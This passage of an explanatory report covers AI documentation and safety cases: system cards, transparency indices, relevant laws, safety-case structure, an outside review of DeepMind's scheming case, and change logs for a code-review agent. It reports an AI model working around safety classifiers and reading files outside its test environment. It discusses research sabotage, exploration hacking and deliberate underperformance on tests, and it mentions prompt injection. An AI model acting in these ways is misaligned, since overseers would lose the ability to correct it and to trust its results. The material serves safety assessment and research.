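| Quantitative analyses | None yet | Cancers cleared: 20% without the software, 11% with it, a drop of 9 points (at least 6.6 with 95% confidence). For dense breasts, a drop of 6.7 points (at least 2.9). Extra recalls: 7 per 1,000 |
| Ethical considerations | Needless biopsies, overdiagnosis, radiologists losing skill | Overdiagnosis not measured |
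| Caveats | Results on past images may not hold in live use | Benefit uncertain for dense breasts |
| Permissions and assumptions | The software can mark images but not send letters. Radiologists record a decision before they see its marks | Unchanged |

The software reaches both pass marks on the images tested. But the claim covered women imaged on either of the hospital's machines, and nobody tested the software on images from the older one. Someone with only the release card might notice that the images came from one machine, but would not know that the parties had planned to test both. The hospital should therefore keep the planning card unchanged and write the release card as a separate document.

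### From model cards to system cards

The leading AI companies now mostly publish *system cards*, which describe a model together with its safeguards and parts of its deployment. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. System cards have since become much longer, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show why a card for the model alone is no longer enough. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic notes in each section of the card which of the two it tested.

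Even so, the descriptions don't quite match. In the summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but in the introduction to the tests it "has no safeguards". Perhaps Anthropic tests it with the safeguards off and sells it with some of them on, but the reader has to guess. Some of the biology results also come from an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed. Anthropic also mixed up the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the change log of their *System Card* (2026), it labelled figures in three sections "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

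OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents a similar difficulty. OpenAI tested the model's responses to harmful requests without the product's other safeguards, but tested responses to users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. An application builder who copied scores from both tables would combine results from two configurations. OpenAI also warns that it built many of the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

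System cards now cover tools as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their systems against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An attacker might do this to the payroll company's code reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in one automated test, up from 96.23%, so about 1 attack in 480 still succeeded. Anthropic reports separate results for agents that write code, operate a computer and browse the web.

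In its account of deployment, OpenAI describes how it encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors the model whenever it uses tools inside the company, and alerts people who can stop it. OpenAI has extended misalignment monitoring to customers' use of tools. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for safeguards from training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, enforcement against accounts, and trusted access.

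A card can change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month it had corrected health scores affected by a misconfigured test and added appendices on two more models and a line of always-on agents called dots. Anyone who bases an assessment on a card should therefore save a copy and record its date. New models also come out quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair ten weeks after the card for 5.1.

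A system card mainly gives an application builder general claims about the model. The payroll company still has to write its own description, stating which version of the model it uses and with which safeguards.

### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often neglected limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, although an assessor needs the first two more than almost anything else on the card. Adding a detailed card moderately increased downloads, which gives developers some incentive to write one, though perhaps not enough.

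The best evidence on large companies comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its flagship model and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores fell partly because the assessment became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. They also had to gather the information on six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not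 in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Companies usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score is due to test questions in the training data.

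Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. It also reports that transparency fell in 2025, but this is presumably the same finding rather than further evidence.

The index measures disclosure, so a company that described a dangerous model in full would score well. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and worked closely with the researchers, so a low score can partly reflect a lack of effort.

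### Formats that start with the task

Model cards are slightly awkward for planning because they start with a model. *Use case cards*, which Hupont and colleagues proposed in 2023, start with the intended purpose. They borrow the *use case*, long used in software engineering to describe how a person and a system interact to achieve a goal. Each card has a diagram of the people and functions involved, and a form for the purpose, area of application, conditions before and after use, normal sequence of events, and what happens when something goes wrong.

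None of this requires a trained model. In the hospital's normal sequence, the radiologist would read the image and record a decision, the software would mark suspicious areas, and the radiologist would look again. The two original reviewers would have noticed their disagreement as soon as they tried to write this sequence down. Hupont and colleagues checked their proposal with 11 experts who already knew the EU's AI Act, so the format may be harder for other people to use. It also has no place for test results, so it would supplement a model card rather than replace it.

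*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to plan the evidence. It rates an AI system for one task at a time, because a nuclear non-proliferation analyst needs more from a system than a curious student does. The system gets a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. To reach a level, the system must meet all of that level's criteria.

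The performance rating measures how well people know the system's performance, not how good that performance is. Level 2 requires a known result on at least one similar task. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the actual task, with some estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires developers to measure how well users do their own work with the system. A tool that misses half of all cancers could reach level 4 if its developers measured this thoroughly enough, so the hospital still needs its pass marks.

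Steinmetz and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set requirements and track progress towards them. They consider level 4 an aspiration for most systems, and lower levels are often enough. The hospital's pass mark concerns radiologists working with the software, so testing against it would meet one of the level 4 criteria for performance. The hospital might settle for level 3 in usability, which requires established usability tests and comprehensive training.

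Level 3 in safety and security requires the user to know the sources of the training data. This could be a problem for anyone building on a general-purpose model, because Wan and colleagues found that these sources are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. If the payroll company's supplier keeps its sources secret, the agent can't get past level 2 in this dimension, however well it resists attacks. The company should check whether the supplier discloses them before it promises anyone a level 3.

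### What the law requires, and when

Several laws require organisations to describe an AI system, but only some of them require it early:

| Law | Who writes the description | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Before sale or first use, with updates |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Before high-risk processing starts |
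| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department | At the start of design, and again before production |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | At or before release |

Under the AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* helps determine whether it counts as high-risk. The definition covers what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a vendor can't safely describe a system as a second reader in its technical file while advertising it to hospitals as a first reader.

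The technical documentation must cover the system's design choices and the assumptions behind them, its data, its human oversight and its tests, with dated and signed test reports. A provider could legally assemble the file just before launch, but some of this would be hard to reconstruct by then. The Act also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. No other law in the table comes as close to requiring pass marks in advance.

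The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A vendor should check the current law before planning around these dates. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties, which include giving companies that build on a model the information they need about its abilities and limits.

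The GDPR's impact assessment comes earlier because it is about processing data, not selling a product. The organisation describes what processing it plans and why, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. Training on patients' images counts as processing, so an assessment may be due before the model exists. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The assessment covers risks to the people whose data the organisation uses, so it can leave out much of what the hospital wants to know about the software.

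Canada comes closest to using a planning card and a release card. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when design begins and again before production, to check that the answers still fit the system it has built. The answers place the project at one of four impact levels, which determines the department's duties. This requirement covers only federal departments' use of automation in administrative decisions about people and organisations. Because departments answer the questions themselves, an optimistic team may place its project at too low a level.

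California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy this law, among others. SB 53 doesn't require a description of a particular model before training, so it is little help to someone assessing a planned model.

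An organisation subject to several of these laws may describe one system several times, with small differences that cause trouble later. It is probably safer to keep one target description and copy from it into each form. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposed cards that combine ordinary documentation with the AI Act's requirements. It used a draft of the Act, so anyone who adopts its cards should check them against the final text.

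### Who writes the card, and when

Critics point out that developers write cards about their own products, usually after making the important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues largely conceded the first point, acknowledging that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

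Outside testing remains limited. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release. The cards do include unflattering findings. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Such admissions are some reason to believe the rest of a card, but readers can't tell what the company left out.

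On timing, supporters reply that having to publish a card changes how developers work. A team that knows it will have to report results by group has a reason to collect the data early. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between what Mitchell and colleagues proposed and what developers wrote. It introduced a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the card while they build the model, and the tool helped in a laboratory study.

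A card written only at release also can't show which measures the developer dropped during development. The developer may have good reasons for dropping one. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the results predict anything about real viruses. It gives this reason and still reports the latest scores. OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card to reduce confusion and recorded the change in its log. Readers can judge these decisions because both companies disclosed them. With a planning card, readers could also see when a developer had dropped a measure without saying so.

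People affected by a system may get little from its card. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, note a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better. They propose replacing the ethics section with separate sections on trustworthiness and risk management. That might make cards easier to compare with official guidelines, but a woman deciding whether to attend screening needs a page in plain language, and system cards are becoming less like that.

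The lack of an argument is harder to fix by adding sections. In Anthropic's September card, a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks counts as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic still judges the risk of catastrophe from known biological and chemical weapons to be low, because of its classifiers, access controls and other protections. This is an argument, and it appears in the card, but part of the reasoning is in a separate risk report from August, and readers have to work out for themselves which test supports which conclusion. The hospital's release card has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it gives results on past images but no reason to expect the same results for next year's patients.

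## Building a safety case before the system exists

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It supplies the reasoning that the hospital's release card lacks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains that until then, regulators had mostly given companies detailed rules to follow. With a safety case, the company itself must show that its system is acceptably safe.

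### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers can write a safety case as ordinary prose, but many divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a *claim* as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. *Evidence*, such as a test report, establishes trustworthy facts. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

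Engineers often neglect the argument in a safety case. In the cases Kelly reviewed, he commonly found many pages of technical analysis with little explanation of how it related to safety, so readers had to guess. He adds that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" that doesn't contain an actual safety case.

The payroll company can write a small one for its code-review agent. It claims that no change will enter its main copy through the agent unless that exact version has passed the required tests. An untested change could get in only if the agent went around the merge gate, the gate let the change through, or the outside firm that runs the tests wrongly reported a pass. The company can therefore split its claim into three smaller ones:

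| Smaller claim | Evidence the company has | Evidence it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can add changes only through the gate | The planned list of permissions | An attempt to merge directly from the agent's real account |
| The gate refuses any version without a pass | A programmer's inspection of the gate's code | Trials with failed, late and missing test results |
| The outside firm's reports are correct | The firm's contract | Repeats of some tests on the company's own computers |

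The argument is the sentence about the three ways in. It needs its own support, because a fourth way would invalidate the split. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call a statement that justifies such a split a *side-claim*. The company might support this one by having someone who didn't design the agent look for other ways in.

A *defeater* is a possibility that, if true, would undermine the evidence. For example, suppose the gate refuses every change with a failed, late or missing test result, but recognises changes by number. An engineer could then edit a change after it passed, and the gate would let the untested version through. The company can deal with this by making the gate check that the contents of the change match what was tested.

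Two changes can also each pass their tests but break something when the gate merges both. The company's claim would still be true as worded, so no amount of evidence for it would reveal the problem, and the company has to change the claim itself.

Many engineers draw these structures as diagrams. Kelly uses Goal Structuring Notation, which has different shapes for claims, evidence and context. He recommends it because people often interpret the same long prose argument in different ways.

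### From a preliminary case to an operational one

Companies used to write the safety case last. Kelly says the owners of the Sellafield nuclear site did this for a new plant. After the designers finished a firm proposal, the safety department found hazards that made a convincing case impossible. The designers started again, still without considering the safety case, and the second proposal had other serious problems. Only the third design, which took the safety case into account from the start, was acceptable.

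Late safety cases also tend to be weaker, because the authors have to defend whatever design they are given. By then, people may have forgotten why they made important decisions. British defence standards therefore came to require a series of cases:

| Safety case | When engineers write it | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After they define and review the requirements, usually before detailed design | Scope, main hazards, safety requirements, the planned argument and the kinds of evidence they expect |
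| Interim | After initial design and early validation | An argument revised to fit the design, with the first results |
| Operational | Just before use | Complete evidence about the system as built and tested |

A preliminary safety case argues from the target description and lists the evidence that is still missing. It can use the same headings as the final case. Under "safety analysis", for instance, the developers explain how they intend to show that their safety measures work, and under "conclusions" why they expect the system to be safe.

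*Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, describes a safety case for a new kind of aircraft engine controller, started before the controller existed. Traditional controllers used one central processor, with a separate cable to each sensor. The new design spread the work over several processors that shared a data connection, which could save weight and cost. Aviation regulators scrutinize anything new, so the team wanted to know early how it would argue that the design was safe.

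The team started from a requirement that engine failures cause the loss of an aircraft no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allotted the controller a tenth of that, or one failure in a million flight hours. The team then argued that random breakdowns and design errors would stay within this limit, and that the controller would have the necessary safety properties, such as responding on time and detecting its own faults.

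The team had to show that its timing requirements were correct and that the controller would meet them. It took most of the requirements from similar engines with more than ten million hours of safe operation. It still had to run a simulation and then many engine trials to confirm that the requirements suited the new engine.

The team could leave some design choices open. For example, the preliminary case set a reliability standard that the controller could meet with either one extremely reliable component or several ordinary ones that check each other. Kelly and colleagues report that the exercise increased their confidence in eventual certification, but this is their impression of one project, and they do not report how the certification went.

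Kelly's sketch of an argument for new car brakes is closer to what AI developers tend to write. The argument has three parts, which are that the designers have dealt with the hazards, that the brakes comply with the relevant standards, and that they are safer than existing brakes. Drawing the argument showed that the designers couldn't support the comparison until they had specified which existing brakes they meant. Similarly, the payroll company needs to know how many errors its engineers miss now before it can support its claim that the agent will miss no more.

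### Safety cases for trials and unfinished business

Some organisations require more than three safety cases. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires British military projects to have one before trials involving ministry personnel, before production and before the equipment enters service. A team considering several designs can write a case for each, and may conclude that one can't be made tolerably safe. In the earliest case, the team has to identify what it doesn't know, state its assumptions and justify its plan for dealing with both.

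When a project goes ahead with information still missing, the ministry wants the responsible official to consider how people will learn of any restrictions, how the project will enforce them, and whether the restrictions create new hazards or interact badly with each other. If the payroll company couldn't finish testing the agent on log-in code, it might require the duty engineer to review every change to that code. But that engineer has time for only 20 reviews a day, so the restriction could make the other reviews worse.

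Nuclear companies in the UK have to justify a plant's safety at every stage from design to decommissioning, according to *LC 14*, guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Outsiders can get involved early too. General Nuclear System's *Step 2* describes a preliminary safety report for a reactor design proposed for Britain. The company agreed the report's scope with regulators beforehand, and the public then had more than nine months to comment.

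### Sketches for AI systems that nobody can build yet

Someone writing a safety case for a much more advanced AI may not know how to get the evidence, whereas the engine team knew how to run the trials it had to run. In 2024, *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, set out a plan to write *safety case sketches* for such systems. A sketch describes an argument that a developer might one day make and can include methods that don't exist yet.

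The institute reasoned that models at the time lacked the abilities to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Developers could therefore argue that a model was safe because it lacked those abilities. A more capable model would need a different argument, and the institute wanted researchers to find the gaps in that argument well before anyone had to rely on it.

Writing a sketch requires guessing many details. The institute thinks writers should do so anyway, because it is easier to find flaws in a detailed argument than in a general one. But a detailed sketch applies to fewer systems.

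The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is about a slightly superhuman model that an AI company uses for its own research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The worry is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results, and that staff might not be able to tell.

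The company trains the model through debate. One AI system, the *prover*, breaks an answer down into smaller claims, and another, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The judge has to assess only a small piece of the dispute, not the whole answer. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, enough training should make the system honest, which here means that it gives correct answers.

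A developer using this argument would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both systems close to the best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the model can't do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a 12-hour run involves 2,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run then has two bad actions, and a run with 20 is practically impossible if errors are random.

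But a model sabotaging research may not make its errors at random. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take 20 bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues recognise that their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the data centre. A model could misbehave in a random tenth of its runs without coordinating, though, so the developer would need to limit errors in any single run as well as the average.

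The largest gap Buhl and colleagues acknowledge concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reward and strengthen them. The first claim requires evidence that this hasn't happened, and they don't yet know how to get it. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

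The second claim has gaps as well. A dishonest system might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The authors hope that a new form of debate prevents this, but it relies on the final answer staying the same when the estimated probabilities change slightly, and they leave the evidence for that blank too. They also expect reliable human judgements to be hard to get, since debaters can exploit people's biases.

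The sketch covers only the risk that the copy in the data centre sabotages research. A real safety case would also have to cover malicious code, escape from the data centre, and the copy that talks to developers. The argument assumes that serious harm takes many errors, which according to the paper probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch is therefore mainly useful for planning research, and became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda.

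### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

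*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

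The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby for writing and examining safety cases. It aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, looked for defeaters and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the original conclusion is unjustified.

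The reviewers weighed each piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A model that lacks stealth would probably score poorly on a stealth test, but so would a very stealthy model that was deliberately underperforming, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical estimates because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

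They had trouble with the scope before they got to the tests. Five entries that belong in any target description were missing or unclear:

| Entry | What the reviewers couldn't establish |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research |
| Property claimed | How much harm counts as "severe" |
| System boundary | Whether the "AI model" is the language model alone or includes its memory, tools and guardrails |
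| Environment | Whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| Period | What would end the case's validity; DeepMind extended it to immediate successors within four months but set no measurable limits |

In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm that is significant for humanity, and had left society to decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, DeepMind has to say how much harm its own case covers. This seems right, because a company can state what its argument covers without claiming to set the threshold for everyone else.

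The reviewers had to define severe harm before they could continue. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale, and counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They presumably meant "greater than 100 fatalities", as their appendix says, since an upper limit would make little sense.

The reviewers' definition of severe harm affects one of their own objections. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't do severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do any. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which nobody needed stealth, the 2024 CrowdStrike crash and a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Knight Capital lost a little over $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so only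 the CrowdStrike crash clearly counts against DeepMind's assumption. That one case is enough to show that the assumption needs better support.

The missing period matters especially because AI companies are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind's case assumes are absent. One is a model's understanding of its own situation, which makes it better at useful work. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

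The reviewers also praised the case for its clear main claim and structure and its thoughtful tests, and called DeepMind's decision to make the tests public "commendable". The company had been unusually open about how its conclusion depended on the tests and about some of the argument's weaknesses. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Their criticism may be too harsh, because they applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the case had supported one. A research paper can reasonably leave more questions open, and DeepMind may have had definitions that it didn't publish. The review is also weak evidence that Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods, because Bloomfield helped to create it and the team didn't try another method for comparison.

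### What the reviewers recommend

Barrett and colleagues want developers to hand over a structured case that states the decision, the exact version of the system, the conditions of use, the weakest parts of the argument and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. Developers should describe the system and its surroundings explicitly, and show confidential material to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. If they can't share something, they should at least disclose that it exists and what it contributes to the argument.

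The company, rather than named employees, should be the author of the safety case, because the company is responsible for releasing the model. It is also easier to criticise a company's argument than a colleague's.

Reviewers should try to show that the system is not safe. Each should work alone at first, deciding what the dangers are and which evidence is weakest before reading the developer's assessment. They should then discuss their findings as a group. This makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same problem.

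An early review may not need four person-months. Many of the main doubts came up when the team first read the case, after only brief training in the method. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information before going further. The hospital could likewise send back a preliminary case that doesn't state whether the software or the radiologist reads the image first.

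### Should AI follow older safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when the project starts and update it until they retire the system. Many AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

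Some complaints about AI safety cases are more specific. One case supports a claim directly with evidence and gives no argument to connect them. Some researchers propose separate cases for stages such as initial training, but this can hide how a decision at one stage affects the next. Critics have come to believe that testing can stop once a developer has presented a convincing case, although military safety engineers keep reassessing equipment until it is withdrawn.

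As an alternative, they outline an argument that covers development, deployment and what happens afterwards. For example, to address the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, developers first try to remove the hazard, but they can't remove every relevant fact from a huge body of training data. They then train the model to refuse such requests, add further protection because this training is imperfect, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The outline is only an illustration, and the authors acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

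This criticism applies to DeepMind's case but only partly to the debate sketch, since two of the sketch's four claims are about training. Barrett and colleagues likewise objected that DeepMind's case relied on tests of the model and offered no assurance about the company's processes, such as how it controls updates.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, argue that traditional safety cases work best for systems with clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that AI systems mostly lack these features. There may also be no agreed right answer to test an AI system against, so developers often argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before.

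Lee and colleagues therefore propose reusable templates, based on a review of 112 studies. The templates classify claims, arguments and evidence, and offer standard patterns for recurring problems. One pattern compares a system with existing practice when there are no agreed right answers, and another keeps a safety case current as the model changes. The payroll company could use the comparison pattern for its claim about missed errors. Lee and colleagues apply the templates to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. This example shows how someone might use them, but not whether the result is more reliable than a case written from scratch.

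These proposals conflict less than they seem to. Both require people to update the case as the system changes, and Feakins and colleagues also want standard argument patterns for language models. They disagree more about how far careful development can replace testing. An engineer can often calculate what a thicker metal part will do, but a developer who filters the training data has to test the model to learn how much difference the filtering made. Feakins and colleagues are right that the decision to filter belongs in the case and that developers should record it when they make it, but it is weaker evidence of safety than a comparable decision about an engine.

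People may fill in a template without thinking. Safety engineers call the result *paper safety*, a document that gets a system approved without making it safer. A template could make this worse by making a weak argument look complete, but it can also help by showing an assessor that a side-claim has been left blank.

### Bias and influence

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. He would prefer researchers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to safety cases focused on deployment, which they also dislike.

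Their reply describes good practice, but doesn't show that people under commercial pressure will follow it. Specific duties to look for evidence against the safety case seem more useful. The Ministry of Defence wants safety case reports to include any evidence that might invalidate the case, and what the project did about it. The AI Security Institute expects AI safety cases to draw on *red teams*, people who try to break the safety measures. It says a failed attack is reassuring only if there is reason to think the attackers were capable and had an incentive to succeed.

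Writing an argument down can also make its author less confident. Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch clarified their thinking, and they ended up with a list of things they couldn't show. They weren't trying to get a product approved, though, and people writing for a company might find it harder to leave gaps in the argument.

Other sceptics doubt that safety cases will change what companies do. A company racing its competitors may release a model even if it can't make a convincing case, and the least responsible companies are the least likely to care. On this view, researchers would do better to publish reports on the risks they find, which are useful to outsiders whether or not the company holds the model back. The two approaches can share most of their evidence, but a risk report doesn't require anyone to conclude that the system is safe enough.

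Practitioners in older industries generally think safety cases help, but there has been little research on whether they do, and companies have produced bad ones. ONR's *Safety cases*, the British nuclear regulator's new guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on shortcomings in the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that was lost in a fatal accident. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the guide as part of an effort to make safety cases practical again. If the nuclear industry still needs this correction after six decades of experience, AI companies could easily end up with long documents that nobody uses.

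A safety case has more influence when someone other than its author can reject it. Some military authorities can stop equipment from entering service if its case doesn't satisfy them. On a smaller scale, the payroll company's insurer can refuse to cover the trial until someone has tried and failed to merge a change directly from the agent's account.

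## Managing changes and checking the finished system

The payroll company's insurer will assess the code-review agent in February 2027 and start covering its mistakes in March. In between, the supplier may replace the model, an engineer may loosen a merge rule, and somebody may delete a slow test. If nobody tracks these changes, the insurer will be covering an agent that no one has assessed.

To prevent this, the parties first freeze the baseline, the dated description they signed. They log every later departure from it and decide which ones require reopening the assessment. Before the system goes into use, they check the finished system and its real surroundings against the current baseline.

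### Freezing a reactor design

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses reactor designs in Britain, often before anyone has chosen a site. Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the applicant, usually the reactor's vendor, submits a *Design Reference*, which lists all the documents that define the plant. ONR expects the applicant to freeze this list on an agreed date, the *Design Reference Point*. The safety and security cases have to exactly match the plant defined by the Design Reference.

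The vendor also keeps a master list of every document it has submitted, changed or withdrawn, and ONR agrees a cut-off date for new information in each step of the assessment. Otherwise assessors could spend months on a chapter that the vendor has already rewritten.

The vendor can still change the design after the freeze, but ONR wants as few changes as practicable unless safety or security requires them. The vendor sorts proposed changes by their possible effect on safety and security, has committees oversee the sorting, and alerts ONR to the more significant changes. If a significant change comes late, ONR must agree that it can still fit within the assessment. The vendor then adds the agreed changes to the Design Reference and settles a new freeze date with ONR.

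A design can also stay frozen for so long that a plant could match its description perfectly and still be out of date. If a vendor fixed its design several years before the assessment, ONR wants evidence that the vendor has considered later developments, such as new standards, operating experience and changes in security threats.

ONR's indicative timetable for the three steps is four years. In 2024, ONR expected its assessment of Rolls-Royce's small reactor to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. An AI supplier may replace its model several times in that time, so a baseline for an AI system has to cover a shorter period or allow for some changes in advance.

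### Keeping a change log

Suppose the payroll company freezes its baseline on 1 February. By the end of April, its log might look like this:

| Date | Departure from the baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The agent's comments open with a shorter greeting | Log only |
| 10 March | The gate counts related changes together, so that engineers can't avoid the size limit by splitting them | Reassess claims A and B, about untested code and operating conditions |
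| 22 March | The supplier replaces the model | Test claim C, about missed errors, again. Confirm that the gate and permissions are unchanged |
| 6 April | Engineers and their coding agents submit 130 changes a day | Above the stated range of 80 to 100. Check the duty engineer's workload |
| 19 April | A tester deletes the tests that cover who may see which payslip | Stop the agent's merges until the tests are back |

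The company can decide whether a departure matters by tracing it through the safety case. Each claim depends on particular facts about the system and its environment, and has to be reassessed if any of those facts change. No claim depends on the greeting, so changing it doesn't require any reassessment. The claim about missed errors depends mostly on the model, so the old test results no longer support it once the model changes. If the safety case doesn't state what each claim depends on, the company has to reassess everything or guess.

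The departure on 10 March is an improvement, but it still needs checking. The new rule might group unrelated changes or have a bug that lets a large change through. Under the company's description, a change to the merge rules or the model also ends the period it covers. On both dates, the agent should therefore stop merging until the parties agree on a new baseline.

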